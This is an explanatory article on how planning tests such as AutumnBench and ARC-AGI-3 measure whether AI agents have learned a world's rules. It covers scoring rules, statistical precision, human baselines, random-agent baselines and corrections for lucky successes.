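Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about goals of depth 1 that the agent must reach at the next step. Even if an agent has a perfect record on all such goals, we can learn nothing from it about any individual transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action is best for each goal, not how likely it is to work. If all actions have the same effects, for example, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

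Theorem 2 doesn't apply to Goal B, which allows more than one step, but a simpler argument does. In a finite world where the agent can get from any state to any other, an agent that acts at random will eventually visit every state with probability 1. Without a time limit, it is therefore a perfect agent for every "eventually" goal of depth 1, even though it knows nothing about the world's rules.

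So success at Goal B is informative only if the test limits the number of actions, since a random agent is more likely to reach the goal by chance the more actions it gets. If the test allowed exactly nine actions, a random agent would choose among 30⁹ possible sequences, of which 36 work, so its chance of success would be about 2 in a trillion.

A single success also covers only a small part of the world. An agent can reach Goal B using as few as nine of the door world's 1,230 combinations of state and action. It has probably learned that the right arrow works the same way in every row, but reaching the goal doesn't prove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *World Models in Pieces* that agents often succeed despite having a completely wrong model of dynamics that are irrelevant to the task.

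Lu and colleagues argue that this patchiness is unavoidable. They proved that for a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state alone, no failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth. Shortfalls can compound over a long sequence of sub-goals. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on each one would be only half as good as possible after 69. They therefore check each transition separately, with bets like those in the 2025 proof, and certify only the transitions where the agent's choices agree with the true probability. The tester needs to know that probability or have a good estimate of it.

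In a maze with 625 states, the agent fetched a key and opened a door by a nearly optimal route when both were at certified transitions. When the task involved a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The same agent would therefore have passed or failed a one-goal test depending on where the tester put the objects.

A single goal can reveal only part of how an agent's world works, even at best. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an observer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities learns from being told which policy is optimal for one reward. For any reward that isn't the same in every state, the answer in bits is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 41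 states and 30 actions, that is about 201 bits. This is a lot of information but still only a partial model, since the probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

The result holds for almost all possible worlds, though not for ones like the door world, where many actions have identical effects and several policies are equally good. It also requires the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never enters. A planning score of 1 or 0 contains much less information, at most one bit on its own.

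The theorem shows only that an agent's policy contains enough information for someone to reconstruct a model. The agent need not plan with a model, although the title of the 2025 paper's conference version, Richens, Everitt and Abel's *General agents need world models* (2025), might suggest that capable agents do. An enormous lookup table with the right first move for every bet would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything. An agent with an excellent model but a poor planner might do too badly for the theorem to apply. Because either the model or the planning could be at fault, Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail certification.

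### How much should one success change our minds?

The theorems don't prove that an agent that reaches a subgrid goal knows the rules. But the success can still be evidence that it does, and Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is:

odds after a success = odds before × P(success with a good model) / P(success without one)

Suppose, for illustration, that agents with a good model of some world reach the goal 90% of the time, and agents without one reach it 40% of the time. A success multiplies the odds that the agent has a good model by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. If the probability that the agent has a good model starts at 50%, a success raises it to 69% and a failure lowers it to 14%. So on an easy goal, failure is stronger evidence than success.

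This changes if agents can almost never reach the goal by chance. The second row of the table below assumes that agents without a good model succeed only 1% of the time. The third row also assumes that the goal is hard to plan for, so even agents with a good model usually fail.

| Goal | Success rate with a good model | Success rate without | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure divides the odds by | Probability of a good model after success | After failure |
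|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reach by chance | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 6 | 69% | 14% |
| Hard to reach by chance | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9.9 | 99% | 9% |
| Hard to reach by chance and hard to plan | 30% | 1% | 30 | 1.4 | 97% | 41% |

In the last row, a success is nearly conclusive evidence that the agent knows the rules, but a failure means little because most agents fail whether they know the rules or not. To learn from either result, a tester needs a goal that is easy to plan for and hard to reach by accident.

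The calculation also depends on what counts as a good model. If the question is whether an agent knows about the switch, the ratio for Goal A is close to 1, so a success there hardly changes the odds. The ratio for Goal B is much higher, because an agent that doesn't know about the switch can reach that goal only by clicking on the right cell by accident.

Reaching several goals in the same world would be stronger evidence that an agent knows the rules than reaching one. If each success multiplied the odds that it knows them by 2.25 and the results were independent, five successes would multiply those odds by about 58. AutumnBench has only one planning goal per world, so its planning scores can't accumulate evidence this way about an agent's model of a particular world, though scores across all 43 worlds can show how good the agent is at learning new worlds and planning in them.

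## What does an all-or-nothing score record, and what does it leave out?

AutumnBench gives a planning score of 1 if every cell in the target subgrid has the right colour, and 0 otherwise. In the door world, an agent gets 0 for Goal B whether it never found the switch, took the block through the open door but stopped one cell short, or decided the goal was impossible and quit.

The all-or-nothing rule is popular for good reasons. A program can apply it by comparing two lists of colours, so no person or language model has to judge the result. Warrier and colleagues can use it without looking inside the agent. They also don't have to decide how much credit to give a near miss, which is difficult even in a 5×5 grid.

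### Reaching the goal and staying there

AutumnBench's formula checks the final grid, but its prompt describes a check at every timestep. The two checks give the same result if the run ends at the first match, because the matching grid is then the final one. They can differ if the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, as in the general WorldTest procedure.

Suppose the goal in the Mario world is to have a bullet in a certain cell. If the testers check every timestep, the agent only has to fire from somewhere below that cell, and the bullet will pass through it. Checking only the last grid is stricter, because the agent also has to know how fast bullets travel to time the shot.

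A single check late in the run is also harder to pass by luck, and the difference is large even in the door world. An agent that acts at random there will eventually pass through a state that satisfies Goal B. But in the long run it spends equal time in each of the 41 states, because each move is as likely as the move that reverses it. Only two of those states satisfy the goal, so a single late check would find a match about 5% of the time.

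A benchmark can avoid the ambiguity by stating which kind of success condition each task has. *Ego2World* (2026), which turns cooking videos into simulated kitchens, does this for its 105 tasks. Success depends on the final state in 34 of them and on the agent having carried out certain actions in the other 71.

### When every step has to be right

A change in an agent's ability can produce a much larger change in its all-or-nothing score. Suppose a plan has k steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake makes the plan fail. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is p^k.

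| Chance of getting each step right | Average number right out of 20 | Success on a 9-step plan | Success on a 20-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 13% | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 39% | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 63% | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 91% | 82% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% adds less than one correct step in 20, but it more than doubles the success rate on a 20-step plan. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that steady improvement can look like a sudden leap if researchers test only a few models at different points along this kind of curve.

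Language model researchers have argued at length about this. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the suddenness might come from the choice of metric. In their evidence, as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, exact-match accuracy jumped as models grew, while smoother measures, such as the probability a model gave to each correct token, improved gradually. They claimed that the jumps become predictable under a different metric, but as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, they weren't arguing against all-or-nothing metrics as such.

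But the metric doesn't explain every jump. The 2022 paper had already described three text-generation tasks on which performance rose abruptly even under metrics that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large sets of multiple-choice questions with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the right answer and the squared error of its probabilities for all the answers. Both still improved suddenly once the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level.

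A jump in planning scores could be a small gain that the scoring rule magnified, or a real change, such as an agent starting to look for hidden switches. To tell which, researchers would also need to know how often the agent's individual predictions or actions were right.

The formula p^k also overstates the problem for many grid worlds, because an agent that looks at the grid after each action can notice a mistake and correct it. In the door world it can undo any move, so it can still reach the goal after a slip with a couple of extra actions. Other errors come from gaps in what the agent knows. An agent that doesn't know the switch exists will almost certainly fail at Goal B, however reliably it uses the arrow keys.

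### How precise is a score out of 43?

Each of AutumnBench's 43 planning goals is worth 2.3 percentage points. An agent that reaches 15 of them scores 34.9%. If we treat the 43 goals as a random sample of the goals the designers could have set, the standard error of that score is

√(0.349 × 0.651 / 43) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 points. The agent's true success rate on goals of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take nearly 570 goals.

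Warrier and colleagues ran each model only once on each problem because of the cost, so we also don't know how much a score would change if they repeated the test. A single score of 34.9% could come from an agent that always reaches the same 15 of 43 goals and would score 34.9% every time. It could also come from an agent with a 35% chance of reaching each goal, whose scores would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 7 points.

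A lead of two goals, or about 5 points, is therefore very weak evidence that one agent is better than another. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 10 points. But the agents face the same goals, so comparing them only on the goals where their results differ is more precise. Suppose their results differ on six goals, and one agent reaches all six. If the agents were equally good, all six would favor the same agent only 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3% of the time.

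Small test sets can also hide weak abilities. An agent that gets 80% of its steps right succeeds on about 1% of 20-step plans. If tested on 43 such plans, it has a 61% chance of failing them all and appearing unable to plan. Schaeffer and colleagues' other explanation for sudden leaps was similar. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they argued that some leaps disappear with better statistics, when accuracy is measured finely enough to detect small improvements.

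### Twenty people and one model

AutumnBench scores people and models differently. Each model gets one attempt at a problem. For people, Warrier and colleagues collected 20 attempts at each problem and took the 80th percentile of the scores as the human result. When each score is 0 or 1, that result is 1 if at least five attempts succeed, so a goal counts as one that humans can reach even if 15 people fail at it.

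Suppose people and a model are equally good, with a 35% chance of success on every attempt at every goal. The model will score about 35%. But the human score will be about 88%, because that is the chance that at least five of 20 human attempts at a goal succeed.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected score from one attempt per goal | Expected score if five successes out of 20 are enough |
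|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 37% |
| 35% | 35% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |

Warrier and colleagues chose the percentile because their online participants' results varied a lot, which they say was often due to differences in effort rather than ability. They wanted to estimate how well an average person does when taking the task seriously. This is reasonable, since we can't tell how people learn from someone who clicks through the test to get paid.

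The percentile can't separate effort from difficulty. If half the participants don't try and the other half succeed 80% of the time, 40% of all attempts succeed and the human score is about 95%, somewhat above the 80% we want to measure. But if everyone tries hard and only 40% succeed, the human score is also about 95%, more than twice the success rate of a serious participant.

Researchers who test AI systems several times usually distinguish between these quantities. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports both "best-of-4", the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in four attempts, and "mean-of-4", the chance that a randomly chosen attempt succeeds. An agent with an independent 35% chance of success on each attempt would get 82% on best-of-4 and 35% on mean-of-4. AutumnBench's human score resembles a best-of figure, while its model scores come from single attempts.

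The choice also matters with real people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for people who played in person, had one attempt at each game, and received a $5 bonus for each game they finished. Across the 25 public games, the share of players who finished averages 45%. If we count a game as solved when at least a quarter of its players finish it, the same proportion as five in 20, the human score becomes 84%. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two people finished each one. In the hardest public game, two of the 14 players finished.

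AutumnBench's percentile therefore probably makes the gap between people and models look wider than it would if both had one attempt. We can't tell how much wider from the combined scores. Warrier and colleagues could show this by reporting the average of all 20 human attempts alongside the percentile. They could also give each model 20 attempts and apply the same rule, although 20 runs of one model are likely to differ less than 20 people do.

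### Credit for getting part of the way

Goal B requires the block to be at (4,4) with three black cells around it, and reaching it takes at least nine actions. Suppose five people reach the goal, in 9, 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions. The table compares five ways to score an agent.

| What the agent does | All-or-nothing | Cells matched | Subgoals met | Success weighted by path length | Human-relative efficiency |
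|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opens the door but stops at (3,4) | 0 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Reaches the goal in 9 actions | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 115% |
| Reaches the goal in 18 actions | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 44% |
| Reaches the goal in 45 actions | 1 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

The simplest form of partial credit is the share of cells matched, but it works badly here. Three of the four target cells should be black and already are, so an agent that does nothing scores 75%. The agent that gets within one cell of the goal scores only 50%, because the block has turned one of those three cells red and (4,4) is still black. Counting only the cells that need to change would make the score all-or-nothing again, because (4,4) is the only one.

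Scoring an agent by the share of subgoals it completes is better than an all-or-nothing score because it shows roughly where the agent went wrong. The table uses three subgoals: the agent has opened the door, the block has passed the wall, and the block is at (4,4). An agent that scores 0% never found the switch, whereas one that scores 67% found it but failed later. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks robot-control programs by the share of subgoals they complete, and describes this as smoother and more reliable than a binary success rate.

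However, whoever chooses the subgoals needs to know how the world works. If several routes lead to the goal, a list of subgoals based on one route would penalise an agent that found another. An agent can also earn credit by accident, since clicking on every cell will eventually open the door.

The last two columns give no credit for failure but distinguish quick successes from slow ones. *Success weighted by path length*, a measure from robot navigation, multiplies the all-or-nothing score by L / max(L, a), where L is the length of the shortest solution and a is the number of actions the agent took. This measure is useful evidence about a world model because an agent that knows the rules has a good chance of finding a short route, while an agent that reaches the goal by chance usually takes much longer.

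ARC-AGI-3's *relative human action efficiency* uses the same idea, but compares the agent with people instead of the shortest solution, and squares the ratio. The designers thought 50% was too generous for an agent that took twice as many actions as a person, and squaring lowers that score to 25%. To save money, the testers also stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions, when it could score at most 4%.

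ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the human number as the median action count among people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it. In the door world, the median is 12, so an agent that takes 18 actions scores (12/18)² = 44%. An agent that takes nine would score 178%, but the rules cap each level at 115%.

The score also depends on the choice of human baseline. Until April 2026, ARC Prize used the second-best person's action count, which would be 10 in the door world, and capped each level at 100%. An agent that took 12 actions would have scored 69% under that rule and now scores 100%. ARC Prize made the change because in at least one level a single unlucky early choice could make a player miss the shortest route, and a baseline set by one of the best runs penalized that too heavily. It estimated that the changes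 would raise scores by only about half a point. But *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns against comparing scores from before and after the changes, because ARC Prize also republished 15 of the games in new versions at the same time.

*Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle environments, also reports efficiency relative to the fewest possible actions. This measure doesn't depend on who took the test, but it can be unfair in a world with hidden information. In the treasure hunt, for example, the shortest solution is to click straight on the treasure, which an agent could do only by guessing.

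Efficiency scores can still distinguish between agents that complete every level. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared versions of an agent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. With the strongest model at its highest effort setting, two versions completed every level. One used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, and the other used over 50% fewer. A completion score would rate them as equal. Each version played each game only once, so the difference in actions could be partly luck.

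Even efficiency scores are uninformative when most agents reach the cap. ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, using about half as many actions on average. An agent that used 10% fewer actions than the baseline on every level would get the same perfect score. *VISTA* (2026) therefore also reports total actions.

An agent that has the rules right can still get a low efficiency score. Zeng and colleagues removed the planning tools from their agent and had it play a level in which it had to change a symbol before its energy ran out. The agent's model of the game had correctly reproduced all 252 transitions seen so far, but the agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 when it had the planning tools. An all-or-nothing score would have been the same for both runs. An efficiency score would have shown the difference,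 but someone who read it as a measure of the world model would have wrongly blamed the model for the extra actions.

The most useful way to give partial credit in a test of world models may be to set more goals and score each one 1 or 0. ARC-AGI-3 does something like this with its levels. Later levels count for more, so an agent that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 67%. In the door world, a tester could ask for the block at (1,1), then a black cell at (2,2), then the block at (4,4). An agent that scored 1, 0 and 0 can steer the block but probably hasn't found the switch.

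## How have people and AI systems scored?

The best AI model with a published AutumnBench score, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached 24 of the 43 planning goals in early 2026, and people did better. Today's leading models, released months later, appear to have no published AutumnBench scores, but the best of them score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

### The AutumnBench results

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people in a browser. They gave each person a tutorial on one type of task and collected 20 attempts at each of the 129 problems, or about five problems per person. Nobody took the whole test, so the human score combines many people's results. Each model attempted every problem once.

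The models could keep notes in a scratchpad, but the history they received at each step left out their earlier reasoning, so a model that worked out a rule without writing it down might have to work it out again.

| Model | Tested | Planning score | Goals reached, out of 43 | Score on all three task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 2026 | 55.8% | 24 | 39.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2025 | 34.9% | 15 | 25.6% |
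| o3 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 32.6% | 14 | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 | 20.9% | 9 | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 20.9% | 9 | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 2025 | 14.0% | 6 | 19.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet reached one more goal than o3, but with one run per problem, that difference is not evidence that it is better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached nine more goals than Claude 4 Sonnet, a lead of about two standard errors, so it is probably better at these tasks. It is also the only one of the six to beat an agent that takes up to 1,000 random actions and reaches 39.9% of the goals on average.

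Warrier and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 to check whether the test was still difficult for newer models. It scored above zero in two worlds where every earlier model had failed all three tasks. In 12 other worlds, no model has scored above zero on any task.

The paper's text gives the human score only for the three task types together, as 90.2%. This is roughly the average of the three scores, so people must have scored at least about 71% on planning, even if they were perfect at the other two. That puts the human result at least 15 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. However, the human result counts a goal as reached if five of 20 attempts succeed. If all the goals were equally hard, a success rate of only 28% per attempt would be enough for a score of 70%. We therefore can't tell from the overall figure whether a typical person with one attempt would beat Claude Opus 4.6 at planning.

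People did about equally well in deterministic and stochastic worlds, but the three models in the main 2025 comparison (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) did significantly better in the stochastic ones. This may be because the stochastic worlds are simpler. Their programs have a median of three "on" clauses (rules for what happens under a given condition), compared with six for the deterministic worlds.

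### Do money and better prompts help?

Warrier and colleagues compared each model's score with its cost per problem. Planning scores improved with cost in 16 of the 43 worlds. Averaged over the three task types, scores improved in 25 worlds and stayed flat or fell in the other 18. The researchers take this as a sign of reasoning limits that more computing can't overcome.

The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the comparison is between different models, which differ in more than cost. The pattern can also arise by chance. If only one of five models reaches a goal, there is a one in five chance that it is the most expensive one. Many of the worlds where cost made no difference were either so easy that a few random actions solve them or so hard that nearly every model failed, so a trend could hardly have appeared in them.

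Models that planned better also tended to score higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90 as of March 2026. This suggests that planning scores rise as models become more capable in general, though six is a very small sample.

Warrier and colleagues also tried three other prompts on eight of the worlds, using all three task types. The first gave more explicit instructions, the second was the first refined by an automatic prompt improver, and the third added worked examples from the human tutorial. Each of the three models did best with a different prompt. The researchers describe the differences as modest and conclude that the models' abilities matter more than the prompt's wording.

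This fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored between 17% and 19% with every prompt, and o3, which scored between 15% and 22%. But Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and only 6% with the refined one. The difference is about five problems out of 24, or roughly two standard errors. Since it is the largest of several differences, it could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a large effect. The results also combine the three task types, so they don't show how wording affects planning in particular.

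### How people and models explored

Warrier and colleagues measured the share of a world's "on" clauses that each agent triggered at least once during the interaction phase. They also checked whether each model did better in the worlds where it had triggered a larger share, using a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Agent | Average share of "on" clauses triggered | Correlation with score |
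|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5% | 0.02 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82.5% | 0.40 |
| o3 | 78.4% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.3% | 0.34 |

The correlations are statistically significant for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose correlation falls just short of significance. For people there is almost no correlation, probably because they triggered nearly everything in most worlds.

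The difference between triggering 80% and 92% of the rules can matter because one missing rule can make a goal unreachable. Suppose the door world's program has one clause for each arrow key and one for the switch. An agent that presses all four keys and never clicks the switch at (0,4) has triggered 80% of the clauses but does not know how to reach Goal B.

Still, correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 are modest, accounting for about 9% to 16% of the variation in a model's scores. Some of the correlation may come from differences between the worlds. The largest world has 36 "on" clauses, but at least six worlds have only one, so an agent that triggers it gets full coverage. If worlds with fewer rules are also easier to solve, coverage and scores would rise together even if thorough exploration made no difference. An agent can also trigger a rule without noticing or understanding what happened.

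People clicked on more cells than the models did in most worlds. In one world, people clicked on an average of 75.7 different cells, and the models clicked on 7 to 23.3. Warrier and colleagues' table contains exceptions to their claim that people tried more cells than every model in every world. In one of these exceptions, people clicked on 2.7 cells on average and Claude 4 Sonnet clicked on 9.

The models rarely ran out of room to explore. By the end of a problem, Claude 4 Sonnet had used an average of 1.3% of the text it could take in at once, and even o3 had used only 23%. After adjusting for difficulty, Warrier and colleagues found no relationship between how long o3 explored and how well it scored, and only a weak one for Qwen3-235B.

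People and models differed most clearly in their use of resets and waiting. In the 2025 analysis, each made up about 12.5% of people's actions, with repeated clicks and key presses counted once. For the three models in the main comparison, the two together made up at most 11.5%.

Resetting lets an agent repeat an experiment with one change. In the door world, an agent might press down twice and right three times, and find that the block gets stuck at the wall. It could then reset, click on (0,4), and press down twice and right twice. This time the block enters the doorway, so the click must have made the difference.

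Warrier and colleagues looked for this kind of experiment by comparing the actions just before and just after each reset. They found the longest series of actions that appeared in both in the same order, ignoring any others in between. In the example, four of the five actions match, for a ratio of 0.8. People averaged 0.64, while the models' averages ranged from 0.19 for o3 to 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

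People may therefore have been repeating experiments more deliberately. But part of the difference could come from the interface. Doing nothing in the browser counts as waiting, so someone who stops to think for ten seconds adds 30 to 80 waits, while a model waits only when it selects that action. The comparison counts waits like any other action, so if someone paused to think both before and after a reset, the pauses would look like a repeated experiment.

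Waiting can matter a lot in worlds that change on their own. In one prediction task, Claude 4 Sonnet began with a single blue cell. According to its notes, it pressed right, saw the cell move left, and concluded that the arrow keys were reversed. It then tested the other keys, the edges of the grid and several clicks, but its notes don't mention waiting. In the test recording, the cell wandered while the agent in the recording did nothing. The model had apparently mistaken random movement for the effect of its own key presses.

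People's actions also became more focused as they explored. The measure is close to 1 when an agent uses its actions equally often and close to 0 when it mostly repeats one. People had lower values than the models, both overall and at the end. Warrier and colleagues see this as a sign of learning, although an agent that has given up and keeps pressing the same key would also have a low value.

All these findings are associations. People explored differently from the models and scored higher, but they also differ from the models in many other ways. To find out how much exploration matters, researchers could have a model reset and wait more often, then see whether its score improves.

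### Newer models on ARC-AGI-3

Many of the newest models have official scores on ARC-AGI-3, where the player also has to discover the goal. The first score below is from the test's launch in March 2026, as reported by the magazine R&D World. The rest are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 7.78% |
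| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.00% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of any model in July. It completed five public games that no model had completed before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Less than six weeks later, GPT-6 scored more than three times as high.

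Not every new model does well on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored only 2.55% on it, but 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles that don't require exploration. So a model can be very good at working out rules from examples and still do badly when it has to explore for itself.

These scores also depend on how much a model can remember. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, software called the Standard harness keeps only a model's notes, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning. The 99.95% listed for GPT-6 matches its result with the Provider Adapter.

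ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, one version of GPT-6, at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with no reasoning effort. The maximum-effort run was also the cheapest of the six Standard runs, at about $26,000.

Preserved reasoning may help a model avoid working out the same rules repeatedly. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. In one game, it recorded which cells controlled which parts of a mechanism, how long each part was, and the order in which it planned to change them. ARC Prize describes these notes as a symbolic world model. The notes are more direct evidence that the model had represented some of the game's rules than a score is, though ARC Prize chose the examples because they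 were striking. Zeng and colleagues found that, on the public games, giving a model extra tools can also raise its score.

### What the newest models might score on AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues have not published AutumnBench results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, and as of early December 2026 nobody else appears to have either. Zeng and colleagues, who tested GPT-6 Astra on other benchmarks, say the strongest models score below people on AutumnBench, but their source is the 2025 study, which tested much older models.

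The newest models would probably score well above the 55.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 got on planning in AutumnBench. At about the same time, Opus 4.6 was getting 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, where newer models now score nearly 100%. But its two scores aren't directly comparable, because a model that learns some of ARC-AGI-3's rules can still score close to zero if it misreads the goal or wastes actions.

There are also reasons to doubt that the newest models would reach every AutumnBench goal. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic and change only when the player acts, while many AutumnBench worlds involve chance or change on their own. AutumnBench's original procedure also discards a model's reasoning after each step, much as the Standard harness does, and GPT-6 Astra scored far lower under those conditions. A new test would need to run models both with and without their earlier reasoning. It would also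 need to record how they explore, since the findings about resets, waiting and triggered rules come from models more than a year old.

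## How can an agent reach the goal without knowing the rules?

The simplest way is luck. Warrier and colleagues gave AutumnBench's planning goals to an agent that learns and remembers nothing. At each step it picks at random from six types of action: the four arrow keys, a click and a wait. If it picks a click, it also picks the cell at random. They ran it about 50 times in each world, for up to 1,000 steps per run, and on average it reached the goal 39.9% of the time. It succeeded in every run in nine worlds and in no run in 13, though with only about 50 runs per world, its true success rate in those 13 could be as high as about 6%.

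Five of the six language models with published planning scores did worse than the random agent, but they aren't necessarily worse than chance, because the random agent had many more steps. In a run of 1,000 steps in a 16×16 world, an agent sees 256,000 cell colours. Even at one token (a word or piece of a word) per colour, that is longer than any history the five 2025 models built up. Claude 4 Sonnet's histories averaged about 13,000 tokens, which could hold at most about 50 such grids, including those from its exploration.

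The random agent's chance of success depends heavily on how many steps it gets. In the door world, it would almost never reach Goal B in nine actions, but it would get there after a little over 600 on average, so most runs of 1,000 steps would succeed. From the 39.9% we can conclude that many AutumnBench goals are easy to reach by accident given enough time, but not how many of the models' successes were accidents.

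*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares agents on six preview games that ARC Prize released before the full ARC-AGI-3, allowing each agent up to 4,000 interactions per game. On the private games, a random agent solved six levels and an agent built on a language model solved five. The difference is too small to show that the random agent was better, but any understanding the language model had clearly helped little.

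### Correcting for chance

A common correction for lucky successes is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

where "chance" is the random agent's success rate on the same task. Suppose an agent knows how to reach the goal in a fraction k of its runs and acts at random in the rest. Its score will be k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the formula. An agent that does no better than chance gets 0, and one that always succeeds gets 1.

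In the AutumnBench world NRDF6, the random agent reached the goal in 71% of its runs. If a second agent reaches it in 80% of runs, its corrected score is (0.80 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.31. The random agent had 1,000 steps, so this correction is only fair if the second agent did too. The table shows how the correction changes if the second agent had 50 steps, assuming the random agent is equally likely to succeed at every step.

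| World | Random agent, 1,000 steps | Corrected score for 80% | Random agent, 50 steps (estimated) | Corrected score for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27VWC | 16% | 0.76 | 1% | 0.80 |
| NRDF6 | 71% | 0.31 | 6% | 0.79 |
| VQJH6 | 94% | −2.33 | 13% | 0.77 |

With the wrong budget, the correction can make a capable agent look much worse than random.

The correction also has to be made separately for each task. An agent that reaches 17 of the 43 goals scores 39.5%, so correcting its total with the random agent's average gives about zero. The agent may know nothing if those are the 17 easiest goals, but if they include the 13 that the random agent never reached, it must know a lot about those worlds.

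Correcting each task separately requires many runs per task, but AutumnBench's models had only one. A single failure in VQJH6, at 1,000 steps, would get a corrected score of −15.7 and outweigh the results from every other world. In the nine worlds that the random agent always solved, the formula divides by zero. It makes sense to leave out the goals in those worlds, since success there can't distinguish knowledge from luck.

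### Goals that need little knowledge

In some worlds, the goal state can occur without the agent doing anything. For example, if a green plant grows one cell taller at each timestep and the goal requires a green cell at the top of the grid, the agent only has to wait.

At least five of the nine worlds that the random agent always solved are among the 25 that visibly change by themselves. One of them is the world with the wandering blue cell that misled Claude 4 Sonnet. But at least five of the 13 worlds that the random agent never solved also change by themselves, so such change alone doesn't make a goal easy. A second baseline that only waits would show which goals can be reached without acting.

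Other goals, such as Goal A in the door world, depend on one small part of the rules. A designer can find such goals by deleting one rule at a time from the world's program and checking whether the goal is still reachable. For example, deleting the switch rule leaves Goal A reachable but makes Goal B unreachable.

An agent may also recognise the world. Warrier and colleagues label 14 of their worlds as versions of known board or puzzle games and six as similar to Atari games. A language model that has read about Nim could identify it after a few clicks and use a strategy from its training data. It would then know rules that apply to the world, but its success would be poor evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar one. It may also miss any rule the designers have changed.

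Agents can become more familiar with a test after it is published. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier ARC-AGI tests, which used fixed sets of puzzles, became vulnerable to overfitting as developers produced training data aimed at them. Warrier and colleagues keep some of their problems private for a similar reason.

### Learning during the test

An agent that learned nothing while exploring can still learn during the test, because it sees the result of every action. Suppose an agent enters the test phase in the door world without having tried any actions. It sees that Goal B requires the block to be in the bottom right corner. It tries the arrow keys, finds that a wall blocks the way, and clicks on one cell after another until (2,2) turns black. This takes at most 25 clicks, and then it can move the block through the door. It scores 1, the same as an agent that worked out the rules beforehand.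 Such experiments are riskier in worlds where a mistake can't be undone, because the agent can't reset during the test.

By the end, this agent does know about the switch. Its success is fair evidence that it can learn what it needs for a goal it can see, but not that it built a useful model before it was given a goal, which is what the interaction phase is for. In Jin and colleagues' two-phase setting, the agent can't gather more experience after it sees the goal, because it must commit to a policy before acting again.

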